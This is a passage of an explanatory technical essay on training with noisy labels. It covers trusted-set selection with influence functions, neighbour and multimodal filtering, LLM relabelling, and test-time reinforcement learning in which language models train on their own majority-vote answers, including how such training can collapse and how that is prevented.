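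On the 50-class version of WebVision, Robust LR raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.8%. But on ImageNet's test pictures for the same classes, the gain was only 0.3 points. Augmentation is similarly limited with the airplanes, because a tilted, recoloured photograph of an airplane above the sea usually still shows the sea.

### Growing a trusted set

A trusted set is a small set of examples whose labels people have checked. Its labels don't come from the process that produced the errors, so it can expose errors that every model trained on the noisy data would learn. *Few Clean Instances Help Denoising Distant Supervision* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used such a set for relation extraction, where the noisy labels come from a database.

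They start with hand-checked sentences and gradually add sentences from the noisy data. In each round the steps are:

1. Sampling: draw 200 examples from the trusted set, with replacement.
2. Training: train a small network on them to decide whether a sentence expresses a given relation.
3. Scoring: for each noisy example, estimate how much the trusted examples support its label.
4. Voting: count the rounds in which the example has scored high enough. Once the count exceeds a set number, move the example into the trusted set.

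At the end they remove the original hand-checked sentences and train an ordinary relation extractor on the rest.

Step 3 asks what would happen to the network's loss on a noisy example z′ if a trusted example z had been missing from training. If the loss would rise, z supports the label of z′. Retraining the network once for each trusted example would take too long, so Liu and colleagues use an influence function, which estimates the change from gradients:

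S(z, z′) = (1/n) · ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, which affects how far the weights would move. The noisy example's score is the average of S over the sampled trusted examples. A positive or slightly negative score counts as a vote for the label. The estimates had a correlation with actual retraining results of 0.65 over all examples and 0.79 over the most influential ones.

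When the trusted example was "Jeffrey Katzenberg, chief executive of DreamWorks Animation", a noisy sentence that calls Richard C. Notebaert the chief executive of Qwest scored 0.0035. A correct sentence about Ray Ozzie, a chief technical officer "who joined Microsoft last year", scored only 0.00003. A sentence in which Bruce Wasserstein leaves a hotel after presenting a plan for the company Lazard scored −0.0044. Sentences with familiar wording enter the trusted set first, as with ARNOR's phrase list, and those with less familiar wording enter only after similar sentences have been added.

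Some wrong labels will get in too, and the next networks will train on them. The voting guards against a label that passes once by chance. A second safeguard is a slowly updated teacher, a copy of the network whose weights are a running average:

teacher weights = β · (old teacher weights) + (1 − β) · (new network's weights).

If β were 0.9, one bad round would move the teacher a tenth of the way toward the new network. Training penalizes each new network when its predictions differ from the teacher's, which keeps a few bad examples from changing it too quickly. But both the votes and the teacher depend on earlier rounds, so a wrong label that enters the trusted set can influence every later vote, and the teacher eventually learns it.

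To test how many trusted examples they needed, the team took a hand-labelled dataset and added sentences that express no relation but carry a relation label. With 50% noise, the relation extractor's F1 was 27.50 without any selection. With selection it was:

| Selection method | 10 trusted examples per relation | 30 | 50 | All available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a network trained on the trusted set | 31.43 | 34.28 | 35.89 | 36.95 |
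| Influence of the noisy examples on the trusted ones | 27.93 | 28.22 | 28.63 | 30.73 |
| Influence of the trusted examples on the noisy ones | 35.10 | 36.23 | 37.42 | 37.87 |
| The same, with a teacher | 36.52 | 37.82 | 38.04 | 38.69 |

Ten examples per relation gave about 80% of the improvement from the whole trusted set. Influence had its largest advantage over confidence when there were few trusted examples.

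The method in the second row reverses the roles. It trains the network on the noisy data and tests whether a noisy example helps with the trusted ones. This was far less useful, probably because the network used for checking had already learned the errors. The checking model should therefore be trained on the trusted examples, if there are enough of them.

In tests on three relations with noise from 10% to 90%, the method remained stable even at 90%. The version that trained on noisy data failed once the noise passed a certain level, and the teacher helped most when noise was high. But the noise consisted of random sentences with a false label, so the errors were not tied to a phrase like "grew up in".

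The *New York Times* data do contain shared errors, and there the gains were smaller. Here the trusted set was the whole development set, with 4,567 examples. These are the F1 scores on the test set for three kinds of relation extractor:

| Selection method | CNN | PCNN | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 67.75 | 67.62 | 65.99 |
| Influence | 68.78 | 69.27 | 66.56 |
| Influence, with a teacher | 67.13 | 68.17 | 65.78 |

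Selecting by influence beat selecting by confidence by 0.6 to 1.7 points, and using the teacher lowered the result each time. ARNOR needs no trusted set for selection. Liu and colleagues also list a score of 69.93 for ARNOR with a BiLSTM, although they could not reproduce it.

For the three relations plotted, results on the development set improved in the early rounds, then fell back to about the level reached with unfiltered data because later rounds admitted more and more wrong labels. So even with a trusted starting set, the loop isn't safe to run indefinitely, and someone still needs checked examples to decide when to stop.

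A trusted set can also help correct only the errors that its examples cover. In the 710-sentence example, one hand-checked "grew up in" sentence labeled "None" would count against the 210 false birthplaces. If the set contained only "was born in" sentences, a network might accept "grew up in" as similar enough. Rare relations are the hardest to cover. The 4,567 trusted examples from the news data included 479 of a place containing another place, but only eight of a place of death and six of a parent and child. The method also checks only examples with a relation label, so it can't recover a sentence wrongly labeled "None".

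### Neighbours, captions and language models

Checking labels by hand costs time, so other methods look for evidence that is already available. One source is a representation from a model that learned from different data. A language model such as BERT turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, used this to filter labels produced by simple rules, such as one that labels every review containing "good" as positive. They find each text's nearest neighbours, count how many have a different label (closer neighbours count for more), and compare the result with what chance would produce:

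Z = (observed disagreement − expected disagreement) / standard deviation.

They then keep the examples with the lowest Z. In 61 of 70 combinations of dataset, labelling method and final model, this improved accuracy over training on everything, and the average gain over all 70 was 3.65 points. They used hand-labelled validation data to choose how much to keep, but 100 examples were usually enough for that.

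BERT wasn't trained on the rule-based labels, so it can't have learned their errors, but the neighbours' labels come from the same rules. If the method were applied to the airplanes above the sea, a photograph wrongly labelled "ship" might have 20 similar photographs around it, 14 labelled "ship" and six labelled "airplane". Suppose each of the two labels makes up 10% of the dataset and all neighbours count equally. Chance would then produce 18 disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of 1.34. Z is (6 − 18)/1.34 = −8.9 for the label "ship", and (14 − 18)/1.34 = −3.0 for a photograph with the same neighbours that is correctly labelled "airplane". The wrong label looks more reliable, unless the representation places these photographs closer to other airplanes than to each other.

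Lang and colleagues also tried giving suspect examples their neighbours' most common label instead of dropping them, but this mostly didn't help. If most labels in a difficult region are wrong, relabelling spreads the error to the correct ones, while dropping examples adds no new errors. Liu and colleagues got similar results when they flipped the labels with the lowest influence scores.

Photographs with captions offer two kinds of evidence about a label. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (Zou and Xia, 2026) presents REFINE, which evaluates each label using the text, the image and both combined. For each class, REFINE finds which of these three representations best separate that class from the others. It keeps an example if at least one of the chosen representations matches the example more closely to its given label than to any other.

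Zou and Xia tested REFINE on a dataset of food photographs with text, with 50% instance-dependent noise that imitated annotators who sometimes look at only the text or only the image. REFINE kept 55.93% of the hard clean examples (correctly labelled examples with a loss above the median). Of those it kept, 91.88% had the support of only one representation, usually the text or the image alone. Evidently, a caption can help REFINE keep a correctly labelled example when the picture is unusual. Replacing Co-teaching's small-loss rule with REFINE also improved Co-teaching under all four kinds of noise they tried.

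With real errors in a collection of sound recordings, REFINE beat ordinary training by only 0.7 points (61.03% against 60.37%), about the same as the variation between runs. Text and image can both suggest the same wrong class, for instance if a photograph of an airplane above the sea has the caption "View from the ship". If a dataset's labels came from the captions, the captions will agree with them. REFINE also uses the given labels to estimate what each class looks like, and its theory assumes that most labels in each class are correct.

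Another approach uses one model to judge labels and trains a separate one for actual use. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) introduces a version called Delora, which adds two small sets of trainable weights to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The first set changes quickly early in training, when models mostly fit correct labels, and slowly later. The second does the reverse, so it fits more of the wrong labels. Delora keeps an example if its given label has a lower loss under the first set than under the second. A separate classifier starts training only after this selection, so its mistakes can't influence which examples are kept.

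On a dataset of questions labeled by type, with 40% of the labels switched to one other class, Delora selected examples with 99.1% precision and 97.3% coverage. The small-loss rule had similar coverage, 96.2%, but only 59.4% precision. Since 60% of the labels were already correct, the examples this version of the rule selected were no cleaner than the full dataset, which makes it a weak baseline.

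Delora relies on GPT-4o. Its detector learns what a correct label looks like from examples where GPT-4o's label matches the given one. If annotators and GPT-4o both mistake a sarcastic review for praise, the detector learns to accept that error. GPT-4o also relabels the rejected examples, and without these relabeled examples the final classifier's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.5%.

In their 2026 paper *Learning on Imbalanced Noisy Data via Debiased Sample Selection and LLM-Driven Annotation*, Yuan and colleagues use language models in place of human annotators. A selection step adjusted for rare classes first picks examples that seem correctly labelled. These go into the language model's prompt as demonstrations, and the model labels the doubtful examples.

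A language model hasn't trained on the dataset's noisy labels, so it should often disagree with them where they are wrong. How useful this is depends on the model and the prompt. In the Delora experiments, Yuan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o directly, without demonstrations, whether each question's label was correct. Its selection precision was 69.0% and its coverage was 68.8%. At those rates, it would accept about 413 of 600 correct labels and 185 of 400 wrong ones. Newer models did much better in Keinan and colleagues' test on Hebrew text, although they still shared some errors with the database.

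The demonstrations should help the language model learn what the dataset's labels mean, but they can also teach it the errors it is supposed to find. If the selected examples include "grew up in" sentences labelled "place of birth", the prompt presents that label as correct, and the language model may then apply it to sentences that already had the right label.

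## Language models that train on their own most frequent answers

A language model can train on questions that have no recorded answers. It answers each question many times and treats its most frequent answer as correct. In the earlier cases, the model started with labels to judge, or at least a few correct examples. Here it generates the labels itself, and the only evidence that a label is reliable is how often the model gave that answer.

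Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions that later test it, without seeing the correct answers. The steps are:

1. Sampling: the model writes 64 solutions to a question, choosing its words partly at random so that the solutions differ.
2. Voting: a program reads the final answer from each solution, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
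3. Rewarding: a solution earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. Training: reinforcement learning on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely.
5. Repeating: the updated model answers the question again, and a new vote replaces the old one.

Papers on this method call the most frequent answer the "majority", even when it has far less than half the votes.

### Two answers and three samples

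Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the model gives answer A with probability p. It answers three times, then learns to give A exactly as often as A wins such a vote. A wins if it appears three times, with probability p³, or twice, with probability 3p²(1 − p). The new probability is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If A starts at 60%, it rises to 64.8%, 71.6% and 80.3% over the first three rounds, and reaches 97% after five. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong answer that starts at 60% rises just as fast as a correct one. The only fixed points are 0%, 50% and 100%, and any lead over 50%, however small, grows toward 100%.

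The change in one round is p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Ding (2026) derived the same expression in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* for a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm with three samples, where it gives the average push on the log-odds of A, log[p/(1 − p)]. The push is zero at 50%, strongest at about 79%, and fades as the model becomes certain.

Taking more samples makes the vote more consistent without making it more correct. If the correct answer has a probability of 40%, it wins 35% of votes with three samples but only about 2% with 101. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of error involved. A vote can differ from the model's real favourite by chance, or the favourite itself can be wrong. For two answers and m samples, the probability of the first error is at most

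exp[−2m(ρ − ½)²],

where ρ is the probability of the correct answer. This shrinks quickly as m grows. The second error doesn't depend on m, and the model can't detect it from its own answers, because a wrong favourite can win as clearly as a correct one.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved where repeated training leads when any number of answers is possible. If the voted answer has probability p, one update can raise it to at most

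p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its previous version. If the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%.

### The first results

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on three sets of competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training, averaged over 16 attempts per question:

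| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These gains are large for models that were given no correct answers during training. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did nearly as well as it did when trained on the true answers to the same questions.

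Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish solutions. On the easiest level of MATH-500, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% right, compared with 32.5% on the second-hardest level. Its solutions to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens (words or parts of words), and the limit was 3,072, so many may have been cut off. After training on these questions alone, it got 71.2% of them right, with an average of 624 tokens. Accuracy rose less on the hardest level, where knowledge matters more, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

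Taking a vote doesn't require training the model. Zuo and colleagues found that single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training were correct more often than votes taken before it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues compared votes before and after training and found relatively small gains.

### How the average can rise while some questions get worse

Take 100 questions with two possible answers each. On 70 of them the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 only 40% of the time. Applying the three-sample formula to each question gives these percentages of correct answers:

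| Round | 70 questions with a correct majority | 30 questions with a wrong majority | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 54.0 |
| 1 | 64.8 | 35.2 | 55.9 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 58.6 |
| 3 | 80.3 | 19.7 | 62.1 |
| Eventually | 100 | 0 | 70.0 |

Average accuracy rises by 16 points, but the model never correctly answers the 30 questions it used to get right some of the time. Before training, 32 attempts at any question would almost certainly have included a correct answer. After training, this is true of only the other 70 questions.

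Real models show the same pattern, with some exceptions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 questions from MATH-500, rewarding the model's confidence in its own wording instead of agreement with a vote. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to correct, and one changed from correct to wrong.

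Wang and colleagues checked which MATH-500 questions a model could solve by voting before it was trained. After training, Llama 3.2 3B's average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 58.4%, and it solved some new questions, but it failed about 10% of the questions it had solved by voting before training.

Zuo and colleagues give another reason why training can work with many wrong pseudo-labels. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were. Even when the pseudo-label is wrong, a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 unless it matches that label. Only 16.6% of the model's answers matched the most frequent one, so wrong answers often differed from the pseudo-label.

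This figure makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose 10 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer, four give the correct one, and the other 50 give various wrong answers. Those 50 correctly receive a reward of 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct, but training makes only the most frequent wrong answer more likely.

Zuo and colleagues' training algorithm, GRPO, makes this worse. It subtracts the average reward of a question's solutions from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If a share f of the solutions earns a reward, each of those solutions ends up with a weight of

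√((1 − f)/f),

as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out. This is 2.32 for 10 rewarded solutions out of 64 and 0.32 for 58 out of 64. The weaker the agreement, the harder GRPO pushes each solution that has the winning answer.

### Training on one question can help on another

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six questions, one at a time, for which the most rewarded solution was usually wrong. During this training, the model's answers to two other questions changed from wrong to correct. These two were a favourable choice, since they were the two whose answers had become correct when the model trained on them directly.

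In a larger and more convincing test, He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which nearly all of the model's votes were wrong. On each question, one answer received more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the pseudo-labels matched the true answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and on AMC questions improved even though the model was learning to give wrong answers to its training questions.

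Ding's theory suggests that this can happen because a model uses the same weights for all questions. An update that makes it more certain about one question can also make it more certain about others, each time in favour of the answer it already prefers. If most of those preferences are correct, accuracy rises. Better formatting and shorter solutions could carry over in the same way. But this transfer can't correct a wrong answer that the model prefers unless the update also changes that preference.

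### What happens in longer training

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics questions and tested it on others. Its peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. On two of the collections, training on the model's most frequent answers worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder questions, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with incoherent text followed by the number 1.

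The reward for agreement rose suddenly just as accuracy fell. This is expected because when a model always answers "1", all its answers agree. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes the same result for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By then nearly all its answers were "1", which is the correct answer to about 2.4% of the questions.

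He and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing training settings such as the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. The number of questions mattered more. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 questions was stable, but training on 512 or more led to collapse.

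If each question only strengthened its own favourite answer, the number of questions shouldn't matter, and different questions wouldn't end up with the same answer. Ding explains both effects with a model of N questions, in which the log-odds of one of two answers to question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

Here uᵢ is specific to that question, v is shared by all questions, and λ measures how strongly v affects each of them. The shared part could be a general preference for a certain number or format. Every question contributes to the training of v, but each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training.

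If half the questions favour one answer and half the other, their pushes on v cancel out. But a chance shift in v moves all questions slightly towards the same answer. Questions on which the model is still undecided, with probabilities between 21% and 79%, then push v further in that direction. With few questions, the model settles each one before v has grown much. With many, v grows large enough to carry them all along. The critical number is roughly

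N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the chance shift, F(a) is the push at the starting log-odds a, and F* = 0.096 is the largest possible push. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and favourite answers starting at 62%, the critical number was about 536.

Ding then trained a small network to classify whether the sum of three digits was larger than the sum of three others. A version without a shared direction never collapsed. When Ding added one back and made it strong enough, nearly every run collapsed. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but measurements on the untrained network predicted the outcome in only 71% of cases, and the wrong predictions mostly underestimated the risk of collapse.

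Training on a small set of questions can also make accuracy collapse. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, of which it initially got 0.8% right. Nearly all its votes were wrong. Agreement among its answers rose to almost 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. Training on 32 questions with wrong votes caused no such collapse in the experiment by He and colleagues, so the outcome also depends on the model and on how much it gets right on other questions.

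Wang and colleagues tested four methods on five models and six sets of questions, and scored each model at the end of training instead of at its best point. Compared with the untrained model, the 30 results for each method were:

| Method | Better | Worse | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENT | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| TTRL | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Co-Reward | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | 27 | 1 | 2 |

RENT rewards the model for being certain instead of taking a vote. Co-Reward also takes a vote on a reworded version of the question. PC-Dr.DPO is Wang and colleagues' own method. Voting is safer than rewarding certainty alone, but TTRL still made some models much less accurate. On 1,351 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%.

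### Training only on clear majorities

A simple filter skips questions on which the model's answers disagree too much. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the one-third of DAPO questions on which the most frequent answer had the largest share of votes. Training no longer collapsed, even after three passes through the data, and accuracy came close to what the model reached when trained on all of DAPO with the true answers. The filter doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it also worked for a second, larger model.

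One reason for the stability is that the model had little left to learn. The average reward soon reached about 0.9, so most solutions already agreed with the vote. The filter also leaves out the hard questions, much as the small-loss rule leaves out hard clean examples.

*What If Consensus Lies?* proposes a stricter rule that rewards the most frequent answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the next one. This prevents GRPO from strongly reinforcing answers that win with a small share or a narrow lead. But a wrong answer that appears in 90% of the samples passes any test of this kind. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions, so high agreement is weaker evidence there.

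PC-Dr.DPO keeps every question on which the answers differ. It trains on pairs of solutions, one with the winning answer and one without, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. When agreement is low, it limits how much the model changes by giving more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in this order.

It also stores the solutions to a question the first time all 32 give the same answer. If a later vote favours another answer, the model trains on the stored solutions instead. Without this step, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.4% to 56.3% for Llama 3.2 3B. The step protects correct answers from later mistakes, but it also preserves a wrong answer if the samples first agreed on one.

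### Keeping minority answers

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards every answer except the most frequent one, even though a discarded answer may be correct. One remedy is to give rare answers a small bonus so that they don't disappear. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) worked out how strong such a correction has to be.

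In one version of their model, a question has n possible answers. Each answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a second term of strength c pulls all the answers towards equal probability. Below c = 1/n, one answer always takes over. Above c = n/(4(n − 1)), all answers end up equally likely. Between these values the result depends on the starting point, and an answer that takes the lead settles at a share M above one half, given by

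c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M).

With ten answers and c = 0.2, the leading answer settles at a probability of 76% and each of the others at 2.6%. If one of the others is correct, a set of 32 samples has a 57% chance of including it. Without the second term, its probability would approach zero.

Hwang and Hwang calculated that the actual bonus must be stronger than 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G samples, or about 0.29 for 32 samples. This threshold applies if the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A bonus added afterwards must be two to three times as strong.

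They tested the bonus with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. It prevented collapse, and 32 attempts at a question included a correct answer more often than with ordinary TTRL. But a single attempt was correct less often, because the model no longer concentrated all its probability on its most frequent answers. They also proved that a method that treats all answers alike doesn't change their order by frequency, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it the majority answer.

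### Stopping early and fixing the labels

Collapse does less harm if training stops in time. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 questions, with their correct answers. Accuracy on these questions peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other test sets, so a small trusted set was enough to choose the stopping point. Stopping there preserves the early gains but does not correct questions where the model's most frequent answer is already wrong.

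Another option is to take all the votes before training and never update them. In Shafayat and colleagues' test, this made training much more stable, with about the same accuracy as updating the votes throughout. Because the stored answers don't change, a model that starts answering "1" to everything loses reward. Training can't add new errors to the labels, though it doesn't remove the original ones.

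*Co-rewarding* (2025) also makes the reward less dependent on the current model and compares answers across different versions of a question. Rewording a question can expose an answer that depends on a particular phrase, but if the model misunderstands the mathematics, it will probably make the same mistake in both versions. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Co-Reward collapsed as often as TTRL.

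### Checking answers from outside

A correct minority answer can beat a wrong majority if something other than the vote supports it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to the votes of solutions that pass a check. Suppose 18 of 32 solutions give a wrong answer, eight give the correct one and six give various others. A passed check makes a vote count five times. If the check passes 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, the expected totals are

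wrong answer: 18 × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8) = 32.4,
correct answer: 8 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1) = 36.8.

The correct answer now wins on average. If the check shares the model's mistake by also passing 90% of the solutions with the popular wrong answer, that answer gets 82.8 and wins easily. As with two networks that choose training data for each other, the check helps only if its mistakes differ from the model's.

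For some tasks, a program can check an answer without using the model's judgement. He et al. describe systems that run code against tests, compare a proposed integral with numerical values, or pass a proof to the proof checker Lean. Such a check doesn't become less reliable as the model's confidence rises. It still covers only what it tests, so a program can pass its tests and fail on other inputs, and a valid proof can prove a statement that doesn't match the original question.

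In their own experiment, He and colleagues used a weaker check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on Countdown puzzles, which ask for a calculation that reaches a target, such as making 31 from 5, 8 and 9 (8 × 5 − 9). The model solved each puzzle and then judged in a separate step whether its solution was correct. Both models did better when this judgement set the reward than when confidence did. The judgements became less accurate around training step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

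Checking was easier than solving here, but the same model did both, so it could still have approved its own mistakes. The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

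Even a perfect check can accept a correct answer only if the model produces it. If earlier training on the model's most frequent answers has reduced the correct answer's probability to 0.1%, a set of 32 samples will include it only about 3% of the time.
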